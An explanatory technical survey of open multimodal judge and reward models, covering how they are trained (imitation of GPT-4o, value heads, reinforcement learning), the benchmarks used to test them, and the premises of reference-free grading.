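# Open multimodal judge models: scoring, ranking and self-reward without ground truth

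## What a multimodal judge does and how judges are tested

A multimodal judge is a model that scores or compares what other models have written about an image. It is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. Given an image, a question and one or more responses, it returns a grade, a verdict on which response is better, or a ranking from best to worst. Some papers call it an evaluator or critic. Developers use judges to compare models, select good training examples and provide the training signal for new models. A judge is open if anyone can download and run its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

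*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind an early open judge of the same name, illustrates the task with a photo of a toy train with four red cars, standing on a track in a park with potted plants nearby. The question asks what specifics are visible. One response describes a small train with four red cars, and another describes nearly the same scene but gives the train six. The paper's example verdict prefers the four-car response, mainly because of the count. A preferred response can still contain errors. Graded alone, the four-car response gets a score of 85, with remarks that it omits a building and a wooden fence and describes the train as travelling when it is stationary, although it is unclear how one can tell from a still photo. The six-car response also describes the train as travelling, but the comparison doesn't mention this.

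A program with an answer key could do part of this work. If the question were how many cars the train has, the program could compare the response with the key's answer, 4, without needing the photo. A request for a description has no such key, because many different descriptions could be good, and a response may get the cars right and the fence wrong. Older automatic metrics compare a response's wording with a reference answer, or measure how close the two are in a numerical representation of meaning. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that such metrics cannot follow fine-grained criteria. (MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) A judge can follow such criteria, but it has to get the facts from the picture, and it will reward the wrong response if it miscounts the cars.

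### What a judge returns

Some judges return only a number. Developers usually build them by adding a regression head, a small output layer that produces a single value, to an existing model, and then train the result on pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on building such judges, gives the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

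$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w \mid x) - r(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its image, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the model scores the four-car response 2 and the six-car response 1. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the four-car score back above the six-car score. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores would not change it. A score of 2 from such a model therefore means little by itself, unlike a grade on a stated scale from 1 to 5. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes an open judge of this type with 7 billion parameters.

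Other judges write text. *MSRL* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the judge outputs a single label, A or B, for the better response. Newer versions write a chain of reasoning first. Any VLM can judge this way with a suitable prompt, so the approach is far more common than the regression head. Written reasons also give people something to check against the image, but they are weaker evidence of how the judge reached its verdict. In LLaVA-Critic's pairwise training data, for example, the preference comes before the reason, so a judge that follows this format chooses a response before it writes any justification.

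A reward model is a judge whose output is the training signal for another model. Many reward models give only a number, but a judge that writes reasons can also be used as a reward model.

Judges also differ in how many responses they handle at once. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one response at a time. In pairwise ranking, it decides which of two responses is better or declares a tie. In batch ranking, it puts a whole set in order. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, note that the number of comparisons in pairwise ranking grows with the square of the number of responses. Eight responses need eight grades in pointwise scoring but 28 comparisons in pairwise ranking, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

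Showing a judge each pair of responses in both orders guards against position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time. A response won if the judge chose it both times, or chose it once and declared a tie once; one vote for each response counted as a tie. Grades can be converted into pairwise verdicts by choosing the response with the higher grade, but a pairwise verdict isn't enough to work out a grade. If a judge prefers the response that says four cars to the one that says six, we still don't know whether the four-car response deserves a 60 or an 85.

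Finally, a judge may be given a reference, an answer that someone has supplied as good. Reference-free judging uses only the image, the question and the response. LLaVA-Critic's pointwise format works with or without a reference. Xiong and colleagues took the references in its training data from GPT-4o, a proprietary OpenAI model, so a reference is not necessarily correct. If GPT-4o had wrongly counted five cars in the photo, the reference could have misled a judge that would otherwise have counted correctly.

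### How a judge's output trains another model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of two methods that recur in work that trains a model, called the policy, on a judge's output. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and adjusts the policy to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen earlier copy of the policy as the baseline. The judge chooses these pairs before each round of training, for example by preferring a response that counts four red cars to one that counts six.

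Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates several responses to the same input and a judge or a fixed rule scores each one. The algorithm then makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. A judge used this way therefore has to score new responses throughout training.

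### Measures of agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its output with labels from people. The common measures are:

- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the judge's scores rise and fall in a straight line with people's scores.
- Kendall's tau compares two rankings: the number of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by all pairs.
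- Accuracy without ties is the share of pairs with a clear human preference on which the judge picks the same response; guessing gives 50%.
- Accuracy with ties counts "equally good" as a third possible verdict, so guessing evenly among the three gives about 33%.

A high Pearson correlation does not mean that the grades are right. A judge that scores every response exactly one point higher than people do still correlates perfectly with them. Researchers usually use Kendall's tau to compare rankings of whole models. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, turn a judge's pairwise verdicts into an Elo rating for each model and compare the resulting ranking with the one from human verdicts. A judge can get many single pairs wrong and still rank the models roughly correctly if its mistakes fall evenly on all of them.

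What a test shows also depends on whose labels the judge has to match. Xiong and colleagues compared some of LLaVA-Critic's pointwise scores with GPT-4o's scores for the same responses. A high correlation shows that the open judge is a good substitute for GPT-4o, but checking whether GPT-4o was right requires human labels or known answers.

### From GPT-4V to open weights

The practice came from text, where researchers had used GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers earlier in 2023. In November of that year, Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, in the same role. They took 100 captioned images and made a copy of each caption with a detail changed, such as a colour, a place name or a number. Experts and GPT-4V graded both versions out of 100. On the altered captions, GPT-4V's grades correlated with the experts' at 0.687, compared with 0.098 for CLIPScore,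 an older reference-free measure of how well a text matches an image. On the original captions, the correlations were 0.401 and 0.164. GPT-4V agreed with people in 95% of cases when it compared the two versions directly, and in 86% when the researchers derived the verdict from separate grades.

This was encouraging, but the task was favourable to the judge because one caption in each pair contained a planted error, whereas two real responses may each have several flaws of different weight. In February 2024, Chen and colleagues built a broader test, the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, covering areas such as captions, charts, mathematics and text in images, and collected about 17,000 responses from six models. They divided these into 5,883 items to score from 1 to 5, 8,256 pairs to compare with ties allowed, and 1,470 batches to rank without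 ties. For the batches, they measured the edit distance between the judge's ranking and the human one.

Six of the paper's authors labeled the responses independently, with instructions to ignore length and position. This makes the labels somewhat consistent, but it also means that the people who designed the test decided what counts as a good response. GPT-4V's judgments were closest to these labels, and judges generally did better at comparing pairs of responses than at scoring responses or ranking batches.

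GPT-4V was a closed model, available only through OpenAI's paid service. Xiong and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o as the reward model for three rounds of DPO would have cost them about $690. LLaVA-Critic has no charge per verdict, but its users need the hardware to run it.

Version changes in proprietary judges are hard to plan for. When Xiong and colleagues wanted to run MMHal-Bench, a test of invented details that GPT-4 grades, OpenAI had deprecated the original interface, so they had to use another version. They also re-ran GPT-4V on MLLM-as-a-Judge with the benchmark's own code. They found a correlation with human scores of 0.424, where Chen and colleagues had reported 0.490, and an accuracy on pairs without ties of 0.717 instead of 0.773. OpenAI may have changed the model, or some detail of the set-up may have differed, and outsiders can't tell which. With downloaded weights,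 researchers can rule out a change in the model.

Open weights also let a researcher read the probability the model gave each verdict, or retrain the model and see what changes. Xiong and colleagues released their training data and code too, so others can check whether the training data overlaps with the test sets.

### Three later test sets

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to stay hard as models improved. It holds 1,250 response pairs from seven datasets: 183 on general requests, 749 on hallucination (details that are not in the image) and 318 on reasoning. For the general and hallucination parts, four small VLMs judged every candidate pair three times, with the responses in random order, and the team kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Three co-authors, all graduate students, then checked the labels by hand, and two more reviewed the result. They removed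 pairs with a wrong label, a poor image or only a difference of style, which left 932, about a quarter of the pairs they had checked.

For the reasoning pairs, Li and colleagues collected commercial models' responses to problems with known answers and paired responses whose lengths were within about 10% of each other. They had GPT-4o draft the preference labels, then corrected them by hand. On a sample of 100 pairs, agreement between annotators averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

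Because VL-RewardBench was filtered to keep pairs that small models get wrong, a judge can score far below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used for filtering, scored 28.3% overall. On pairs that Li and colleagues drew at random from the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models exceeded 95%. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench is therefore useful for ranking judges but a poor estimate of how often they err on ordinary material. Since hallucination makes up 60% of the set, Li and colleagues recommend macro accuracy, the unweighted average over the three categories, alongside overall accuracy.

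Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, wanted broad coverage and better-qualified labellers. Their 5,211 pairs cover general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For long responses, they hired experts at $250 an hour through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, including specialists for each of 30 academic subjects. Three experts judged each item, and the majority decided. In early trials, the experts agreed unanimously on whether a response was correct only 61% of the time. This rose to 75% after they were told to count only major errors and omissions.

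The expert labels cover 2,421 pairs by the paper's count, less than half of the set. The other 2,790 pairs use answers that came with the source datasets. In the short visual questions, the rejected response is a wrong option or number. Choosing between "4" and "6" for the train tests whether the judge can count, but barely tests whether it can evaluate a paragraph of description.

For the knowledge and mathematics pairs, Yasunaga and colleagues had one model answer each question ten times, then picked one response that reached the right answer and one that did not. The experts read the reasoning behind the right answers and found flaws in 40% of the samples. Checking only the final answers against a key would have missed these flaws. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded those samples to keep flawed reasoning out of the preferred responses.

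*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) includes pairs in which both responses reach the right answer but one has faulty reasoning, so a judge cannot choose between them by the final answer. The benchmark has four tasks of 1,000 pairs each. Three involve generated or edited images, and only the reasoning task is close to judging text about images, though some of its responses also contain sketches. For that task, three annotators checked the reasoning of each response that had reached the right answer. A preferred response needed the right answer and agreement from all three annotators that its reasoning had no major error. A rejected response had either a wrong answer or the right answer with reasoning that all three annotators faulted.

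For the image-generation tasks, Hu and colleagues used paid annotators from Surge AI, again three per pair. The researchers first ran nine judges on the candidate pairs and dropped those on which at least 90% of verdicts agreed. They later dropped pairs on which people disagreed widely. Human agreement on the remaining pairs is high, at about 95%, partly because of this selection.

The three sets also handle position bias differently. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffle the two responses once. Li and colleagues take the majority of five runs in random order. Hu and colleagues run each pair in both orders and count each verdict separately, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%.

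There is fair evidence that a good result on these sets predicts usefulness elsewhere. Li and colleagues had six judges each pick the best of eight responses to problems from MMMU-Pro, a college-level exam benchmark. The gains from this selection correlated with the judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench at above 0.9 for both models that wrote the responses. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 with seven judges and four other benchmarks. However, six or seven judges are few points for a correlation, and VL-RewardBench takes part of its material from MMMU-Pro.

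All three sets consist of pairs. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) returns to batch ranking with 240 prompts based on real users' questions. For each prompt, people ranked the responses of eight models. Each ranking gives 28 pairwise labels, for a total of 6,720, but they all come from the same 240 prompts.

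## How open judges are trained

Developers of open judges start with a VLM that can already describe images and answer questions about them, then train it to evaluate. They can train it to copy the verdicts and explanations of a stronger judge, replace its text output with a single score, or let it reason for itself and reward it for reaching the right verdict. Developers have used the data that Xiong and colleagues released with LLaVA-Critic for all three methods.

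### Copying a stronger judge

Xiong and colleagues assembled about 113,000 training examples on 46,000 images. The judge scores one response in 72,782 of the examples and compares two in about 40,100.

For the scoring examples, they took questions and images from eight public datasets, which range from everyday conversation to medical images. Most of the responses came from VLFeedback, a collection of outputs from 12 VLMs. The evaluation instructions came from seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as the judge. GPT-4o followed these instructions and wrote a score and a justification for each response. Each example has this form:

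(image, question, response, reference if there is one, evaluation criteria) → (score, reason)

The model learns to predict only what stands to the right of the arrow, and everything to the left is context. If $x$ is the context and $v_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the score and reason, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(v_t \mid x, v_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token GPT-4o actually wrote. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, and it has some odd effects on a judge. A score takes up one or two tokens while a justification may take a hundred, so most of the loss concerns the wording of the justification. The loss also ignores the distance between grades. If GPT-4o gave a response a 4 out of 5, all that matters is the probability the model put on 4, not whether it put the rest on 3 or on 1.

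Xiong and colleagues took the pairs from three sources. They sampled 20,000 from VLFeedback, where GPT-4V had rated the responses on three dimensions, using only pairs whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6. Another 9,400 came from LLaVA-RLHF, where people had chosen the better response, and 5,700 came from RLHF-V, where people had corrected a model's response and the corrected version counts as the better one.

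The last 5,000 pairs are ties, made up of VLFeedback responses with identical ratings on all three dimensions. Xiong and colleagues say they added these to make the preferences more diverse. Without them, the judge would have had no ties to learn from. Identical ratings are a rough definition of a tie, though, since two responses can get the same ratings for quite different faults.

GPT-4o also wrote the reasons for the pairs, but only after seeing which response was labelled better, based on GPT-4V's ratings or a person's choice. Its reasons therefore justify the label it was given, and where that label was wrong, the training data contains a confident argument for the wrong response.

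Xiong and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, on this data for one pass. The 7-billion-parameter version's correlation with GPT-4o's scores, averaged over the seven benchmarks, rose from 0.364 to 0.732. The judge had already seen these benchmarks' evaluation instructions in training. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, where the instructions were new and the labels came from people, its correlation rose from 0.151 to 0.314. GPT-4o itself reached only 0.439 there, so a perfect copy of it would have agreed with people only moderately well.

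More data of the same kind didn't help much on this second test. An earlier version of the 7B judge, trained on 53,000 examples from fewer sources, had already reached 0.312. Its accuracy on pairs without ties was 67.5%, compared with 68.9% for the full version. A larger base model improved the scores more, with the 72B judge reaching 0.393.

### Replacing text with a score

A VLM's language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Normally a final layer turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word. In a judge that returns only a number, the regression head described earlier, also called a value head, replaces this layer. It multiplies the hidden state by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

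$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ along with the language model. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* averages the hidden states of all tokens to get $h$. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden state at the last token of the response, when the model has read everything. Both teams froze the vision encoder, which turns the image into features. If the encoder's features don't distinguish four train cars from six, this training can't fix that.

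The loss is the one given earlier for pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons that also underlies Elo ratings. The model assumes that each response has a hidden strength $r$, and that the preferred response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

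The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Its slope with respect to the difference in scores is $-(1-P)$, so training widens the gap more strongly when $P$ is low. In the earlier example, with the four-car response at 2 and the six-car response at 1, $P$ is 0.73 and the slope is −0.27. With the scores swapped, the slope is −0.73, and with the four-car response ahead by 5, its size is below 0.01. Pairs that the judge ranks wrongly, or correctly by a small margin, therefore affect training most.

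This model cannot represent ties. The Skywork team removed pairs of equal or nearly equal quality because the loss would push their scores apart for no reason, whereas Xiong and colleagues had added ties on purpose. Two scores are almost never equal, so a judge of this type almost always picks a winner. This can help on benchmarks without ties. The InternLM judge, IXC-2.5-Reward, scored 84.7% on the general requests in VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 49.1%. Its developers say this is because judges that write text often declared these pairs tied. Ties can't fully explain the result, because a judge that picked winners at random would score only about 50%.

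The scores are also hard to compare across questions, because the loss does not link the score of a chart answer to the score of a photo description. The IXC-2.5-Reward paper reports that the model's average scores differed between types of task.

Both teams did more than collect human preferences. To make new preference pairs, the InternLM team took questions that came with a good answer, had an existing model write several more answers, and used GPT-4o to find the ones worse than the original. For mathematics and instruction following, a program checked the responses against known solutions. The team also dropped pairs in which the preferred response was much longer than the rejected one, to keep the judge from learning to favor responses for their length.

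They tested this filter by training a chat model with reinforcement learning on the judge's scores. The chat model's responses averaged 274 tokens with the filter and 361 without it. The model trained without the filter scored higher on all four open-ended benchmarks, for example 76.2 instead of 74.6 on WildVision. The developers kept the filter anyway, arguing that the GPT models grading these benchmarks give higher scores to long answers, even when the detail is unnecessary. That may well be right, but the benchmark scores alone don't show whether the longer answers were padded or better.

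Wang and colleagues started from LLaVA-Critic's data and two other public collections, removed duplicates and ambiguous pairs, and trained a preliminary judge on the rest. Where this judge gave the preferred response a low score or barely distinguished it from the rejected one, they had GPT-4o write a new preferred response. This makes the pairs clearer, but it may also train the final judge to reward GPT-4o's style rather than quality. They also added about 50,000 human comparisons of step-by-step answers to science and mathematics problems. The final set has about 190,000 pairs, 70% of them with images.

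The Skywork team ran both judges on VL-RewardBench, along with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they had built theirs from. The figures are percentages:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.3 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |

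Skywork-VL Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by almost seven points overall, but by only 0.4 on the macro average, where its strength on hallucination counts for less. IXC-2.5-Reward's own developers measured its macro average at 70.0, which would put it ahead. More surprisingly, Skywork-VL Reward scored two points below its untrained base model on reasoning, even though its training data included 50,000 reasoning comparisons.

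Skywork-VL Reward gives a score without a written explanation, so readers can't check its reasons. In an example from the Skywork paper, two responses to a geometry problem both correctly find that the area of a sector is π/4. The model scored one at 5.86 and the other at −15.5. The researchers attribute the lower score to the response repeating the word "wait" too often, but the higher-scoring response also uses it several times.

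### Rewarding the right verdict

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on LLaVA-Critic, reused the 40,000 pairs in its data. They removed GPT-4o's explanations and the criteria those explanations followed, because they were concerned that a judge trained on the explanations would only learn to reproduce GPT's opinions. Without the explanations, the model has to learn its own way of comparing two responses.

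The prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning between two markers and then put its verdict in a box: the first response, the second, or equally good. The reward is

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{preference}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{preference}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model used the markers and the box correctly.

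GRPO then compares several attempts at the same pair. Suppose the model judges the two descriptions of the toy train eight times, always in the right format, and picks the four-car response five times. Those five attempts receive 1.0 each and the other three receive 0.1, for an average of about 0.66. Training makes the reasoning and verdicts in the five higher-scoring attempts more probable and those in the other three less probable. If all eight attempts agreed, each reward would equal the average and the pair would provide no training signal.

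The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. Choosing the four-car response for its smoother wording would earn the same 1.0 as choosing it after counting the cars. Discarding the explanations also did not remove GPT's influence, because the labels for 25,000 of the pairs come from GPT-4V's ratings.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, the same base model the Skywork team used. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 71.8% to 74.7% on MM-RLHF, another test of multimodal judges.

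Some of the improvement on VL-RewardBench has little to do with learning preferences. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the format, regardless of whether the verdict was right. This produced almost half of the full gain, raising accuracy to 55.6%. On MM-RLHF, however, the format-only model scored 69.6%, lower than its base model.

They also fine-tuned the same base model to reproduce all 113,000 LLaVA-Critic examples, including the explanations, which allows a fairly clean comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning barely helped on VL-RewardBench, where accuracy was 51.6% to 52.5%, depending on which parts of the model they trained. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised accuracy to between 56.8% and 57.9%, still below the 61.5% from reinforcement learning alone. On MM-RLHF, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement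 learning gave the best result, 77.0%, so the explanations are of some use.

Copying GPT-4o helped Qwen2.5-VL much less than it had helped LLaVA-OneVision in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, already had most of the ability it could gain from GPT-4o's explanations. If so, the value of copying depends on how far ahead the stronger judge is.

Skywork-VL Reward, trained from the same base, scores higher still at 73.1%. But the Skywork team used nearly five times as many pairs and added many new human labels, so the difference doesn't show that a value head is the better design. The two papers also report accuracies for the base model that differ by almost three points, so small differences between their results are meaningless.

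### Judges that also answer questions

LLaVA-Critic-R1 can still generate text, unlike a judge whose text output has been replaced with a value head. Training it on verdicts also made it better at answering questions about images. Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 5.7%, which is about three points (from 54.28 to 57.38). That average includes the two tests of judging, but the gain is almost the same without them.

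Scores on video questions improved most, from 46.3 to 53.2, although the training pairs contained only still images. Scores on image reasoning rose from 42.1 to 45.8, and on general visual questions from 58.6 to 60.7. The format-only model reached 49.5 on videos and 43.9 on image reasoning, so about half of those two gains came from learning to reason in a fixed format. On general visual questions it scored 57.4, below the base model, so the improvement there must come from the verdicts. Wang and colleagues think the verdicts help because choosing between two descriptions requires checking both against the image, which is practice in looking closely. The model's answers were best at around step 350 of 400 and then began to get worse.

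Training a model to answer questions does not reliably make it a better judge. Wang and colleagues tested four models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning to solve visual problems. On VL-RewardBench, ThinkLite-VL scored 47.3%, VL-Rethinker 46.1% and Vision-R1 29.3%, all below the base model's 50.7%. Only MM-Eureka did better, with 53.8%. On MM-RLHF, all four scored below the base model. Vision-R1's scores, including 35.3% on MM-RLHF, are so low that it may often have failed to give a usable verdict.

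The damage is partly reversible. When Wang and colleagues trained ThinkLite-VL on the 40,000 pairs, its VL-RewardBench accuracy rose to 59.8%, and its average on the answering benchmarks rose slightly, from 56.72 to 57.54. The opposite order worked less well. Training LLaVA-Critic-R1 to answer questions left its answers about as good as before but lowered its average on the two judging tests from 68.1% to 62.9%. It seems better to teach judging last if a model has to do both jobs.

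Having both abilities in one model makes it possible to select among its own answers. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 answer each question 128 times and then judge the answers in a knockout tournament. It compared them in pairs, the preferred answer from each pair advanced, and a random choice settled ties. They compared this with taking the most common answer and with having the untrained base model run the tournament. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

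| How the final answer is chosen | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 74.0 | 49.7 | 30.6 | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Most common of 128 | 76.4 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 60.0 | 67.4 |
| Base model selects | 77.1 | 55.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 67.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 selects | 78.9 | 60.9 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
| Any of the 128 is right | 94.8 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 93.6 |

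Self-selection scores nine points higher on average than a single answer, and nearly five points higher than selection by the base model. So the training improved the model's judgement of its own work, at least on problems with a definite answer. But self-selection takes a lot of computation, since each question requires 128 answers and 127 comparisons.

The last row shows how often a perfect judge would have succeeded. LLaVA-Critic-R1 falls about 30 points short of that on average, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that its judgement is still far from ideal. The gap somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that attempts a multiple-choice question 128 times will often pick the right option by luck, and a judge may be right to reject a lucky guess with bad reasoning.

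### Unfamiliar inputs and formats

All of these judges learned mainly from examples with images. In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried training a judge without images. They reasoned that a VLM already represents images and text in a common form, so a model that learns to evaluate text might be able to evaluate images too.

Ko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate JudgeLRM-7B, a small, open, text-only judge that writes out its reasoning. They used only about 1,000 examples, drawn from JudgeLRM's evaluations of answers to text questions. They kept evaluations whose ratings agreed with GPT-4o's and favoured those with long reasoning. JudgeLRM always compares two answers on a scale from 1 to 10, so they rewrote some of its outputs as grades for single answers and some on a scale from 1 to 5.

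On MLLM-as-a-Judge, FLEX-Judge's scores had a correlation of 0.332 with human scores, about twice its base model's 0.165 and slightly higher than LLaVA-Critic-7B's 0.314. On pairs without ties, LLaVA-Critic-7B scored higher, with 68.9% against 65.5%. The correlations varied widely by kind of image. FLEX-Judge's was higher than LLaVA-Critic-7B's on mathematics (0.448 against 0.356) and charts (0.471 against 0.421), but much lower on Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images (0.235 against 0.450). This may be because text-only training teaches a judge to check an argument but not to compare a description with a photo.

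As Ko and colleagues trained the judge on more text-only examples, it got better at judging text and worse at judging images. They attribute the decline on images to forgetting, in which the language model gradually loses its ability to use visual features when it trains on text alone. Keeping the training set small was therefore necessary to preserve performance on images, as well as more efficient.

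Judges may also have to handle a new format. Prometheus-Vision, an open judge that preceded LLaVA-Critic, was trained only to grade single responses and could not follow instructions to compare two. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, examines this problem. Its judge, MT-RL-Judge, evaluates images rather than answers about images, but the experiment isolates the effect of format better than any of the other experiments.

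Wu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-30B, an open VLM, on six datasets at once. Each dataset requires a verdict on a single image, such as whether it matches a caption, is safe or looks natural. They trained the first version to reproduce the human labels. They trained the second, MT-RL-Judge, using GRPO with a reward for the correct verdict and a smaller one for the format, much like LLaVA-Critic-R1. On new images from the same six datasets, the two versions scored almost the same. Their average macro-F1, which gives each possible verdict equal weight, was 79.9 for the first version and 79.7 for MT-RL-Judge.

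The results of the copying judge and MT-RL-Judge diverged when the researchers showed them two images and asked which was better. On safety, the untrained model scored 73.1. Copying lowered that to 49.4, while the reinforcement learning used for MT-RL-Judge raised it to 82.2. On matching images to text, copying lowered the score from 59.4 to 55.8, and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly, to 60.6.

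Wu and colleagues conclude that a judge learns the logic of judging from reinforcement learning but only a format from copying. The results fit this, but two other differences could also explain them. MT-RL-Judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, while the copying judge learned only from labels. The copying judge had also seen only single images. FLEX-Judge learned by copying too, but its rewritten examples covered both grades and comparisons. Ko and colleagues found that this variety helped it even when ranking several responses, a task its training data did not include. A judge that learns by copying may handle new formats reasonably well if its examples include reasoning and more than one format.

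### Cost and explanations

Training a judge to copy a stronger one requires the stronger judge to write out explanations, as GPT-4o did for LLaVA-Critic's training examples. Training a value head or using reinforcement learning requires only a label for each pair of responses. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than a value head, because the model has to write several reasoned verdicts on each pair during training instead of only reading the two responses.

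The two kinds of judge also differ in how much computation they need after training. To find the best of eight responses, a judge with a value head processes each one once and generates no text. LLaVA-Critic-R1 needs seven comparisons even in a knockout tournament, and it generates written reasoning for each. A developer who wants to score millions of responses may choose a value head for this reason alone.

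A judge's written reasoning is more useful when it comes before the verdict. LLaVA-Critic gives its pairwise verdict and then explains it, while LLaVA-Critic-R1 reasons first. If LLaVA-Critic-R1 miscounts the cars of a train, for example, the mistake can lead to a wrong verdict, and a person reading the reasoning could spot it. However, the judge's training didn't check whether its reasoning was true.

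## Grading an answer without a reference

Writing a good answer to every question about every image is expensive, and many questions have no single good answer. Most uses of open judges therefore depend on reference-free judging. The case for it has three premises:

- Checking an answer against an image is easier than producing the answer.
- The judge perceives the parts of the image that the answer is about.
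- If the judge perceives an error, it gives a worse verdict.

If a response says a toy train has six red cars and the judge sees only four, the judge can mark the response down without a reference. The claim that checking a description is easier than writing one matters most when the judge is no better at describing images than the model it grades, as when a model judges its own responses.

### Is checking easier than answering?

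In mathematics, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, because following a worked solution takes less skill than finding it. With images, a judge checking the claim that a train has six cars has to count them, just as it would to answer "how many cars?". Checking can even be harder, because a model that can't count the cars can write "a small train with red cars" instead, while a judge that reads "six" has to count. Omissions are harder still, because a judge can only notice that a description leaves out a wooden fence if it has found the fence itself.

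Selection experiments give the premise some support. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o choose among eight responses from LLaVA-OneVision-7B to each exam question in MMMU-Pro, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. But GPT-4o is the stronger model and may have solved the problems itself. LLaVA-Critic-R1's knockout tournament is better evidence because the same model wrote and judged the answers. Selection added about nine points, though taking the most common answer, which involves no checking, gave over a third of that gain.

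A remark by Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests the opposite. Citing earlier work, they say that VLMs are more precise at inserting subtle visual errors into a text than at detecting them. This doesn't settle the question either, because inserting an error is much easier than writing a correct description. A model can change "four" to "six" without looking at the photo.

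The premise probably holds for problems whose steps a judge can follow, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for counts, positions and omissions.

### Does the judge see what the answer is about?

Li and colleagues used VL-RewardBench to examine whether judges fail at seeing or at reasoning. They labelled the type of error in 895 pairs. The error concerned whether an object was present in 531 pairs, the recognition of things such as text, scenes or positions in 184, a visual attribute in 69, a count in 60, and none of these in the other 51. They treated the benchmark's reasoning pairs as one further type, then calculated how often judges from 2024 chose the wrong response for each type.

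Judges were wrong on more than 67% of the existence and recognition pairs, and on 41.8% of the reasoning pairs. For example, GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer in 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B in 80.9% of the recognition pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that basic perception is the main bottleneck.

Their filter kept only pairs that four small models had misjudged, but they did not apply it to the reasoning pairs, which weakens this conclusion. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four, so its error rate on recognition is high largely because of the filter. GPT-4o-mini was not, but the same responses may mislead it. Error rates well above the 50% expected from guessing show that models tend to prefer the rejected responses, which is what the filter selected for.

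The filter may also exaggerate the benefit of larger models. Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting fell from 74.1% with 7 billion parameters to 55.9% with 72 billion, while scaling reduced errors on reasoning by an average of only 6 points. Some of the improvement on counting could come from the small model's artificially high error rate.

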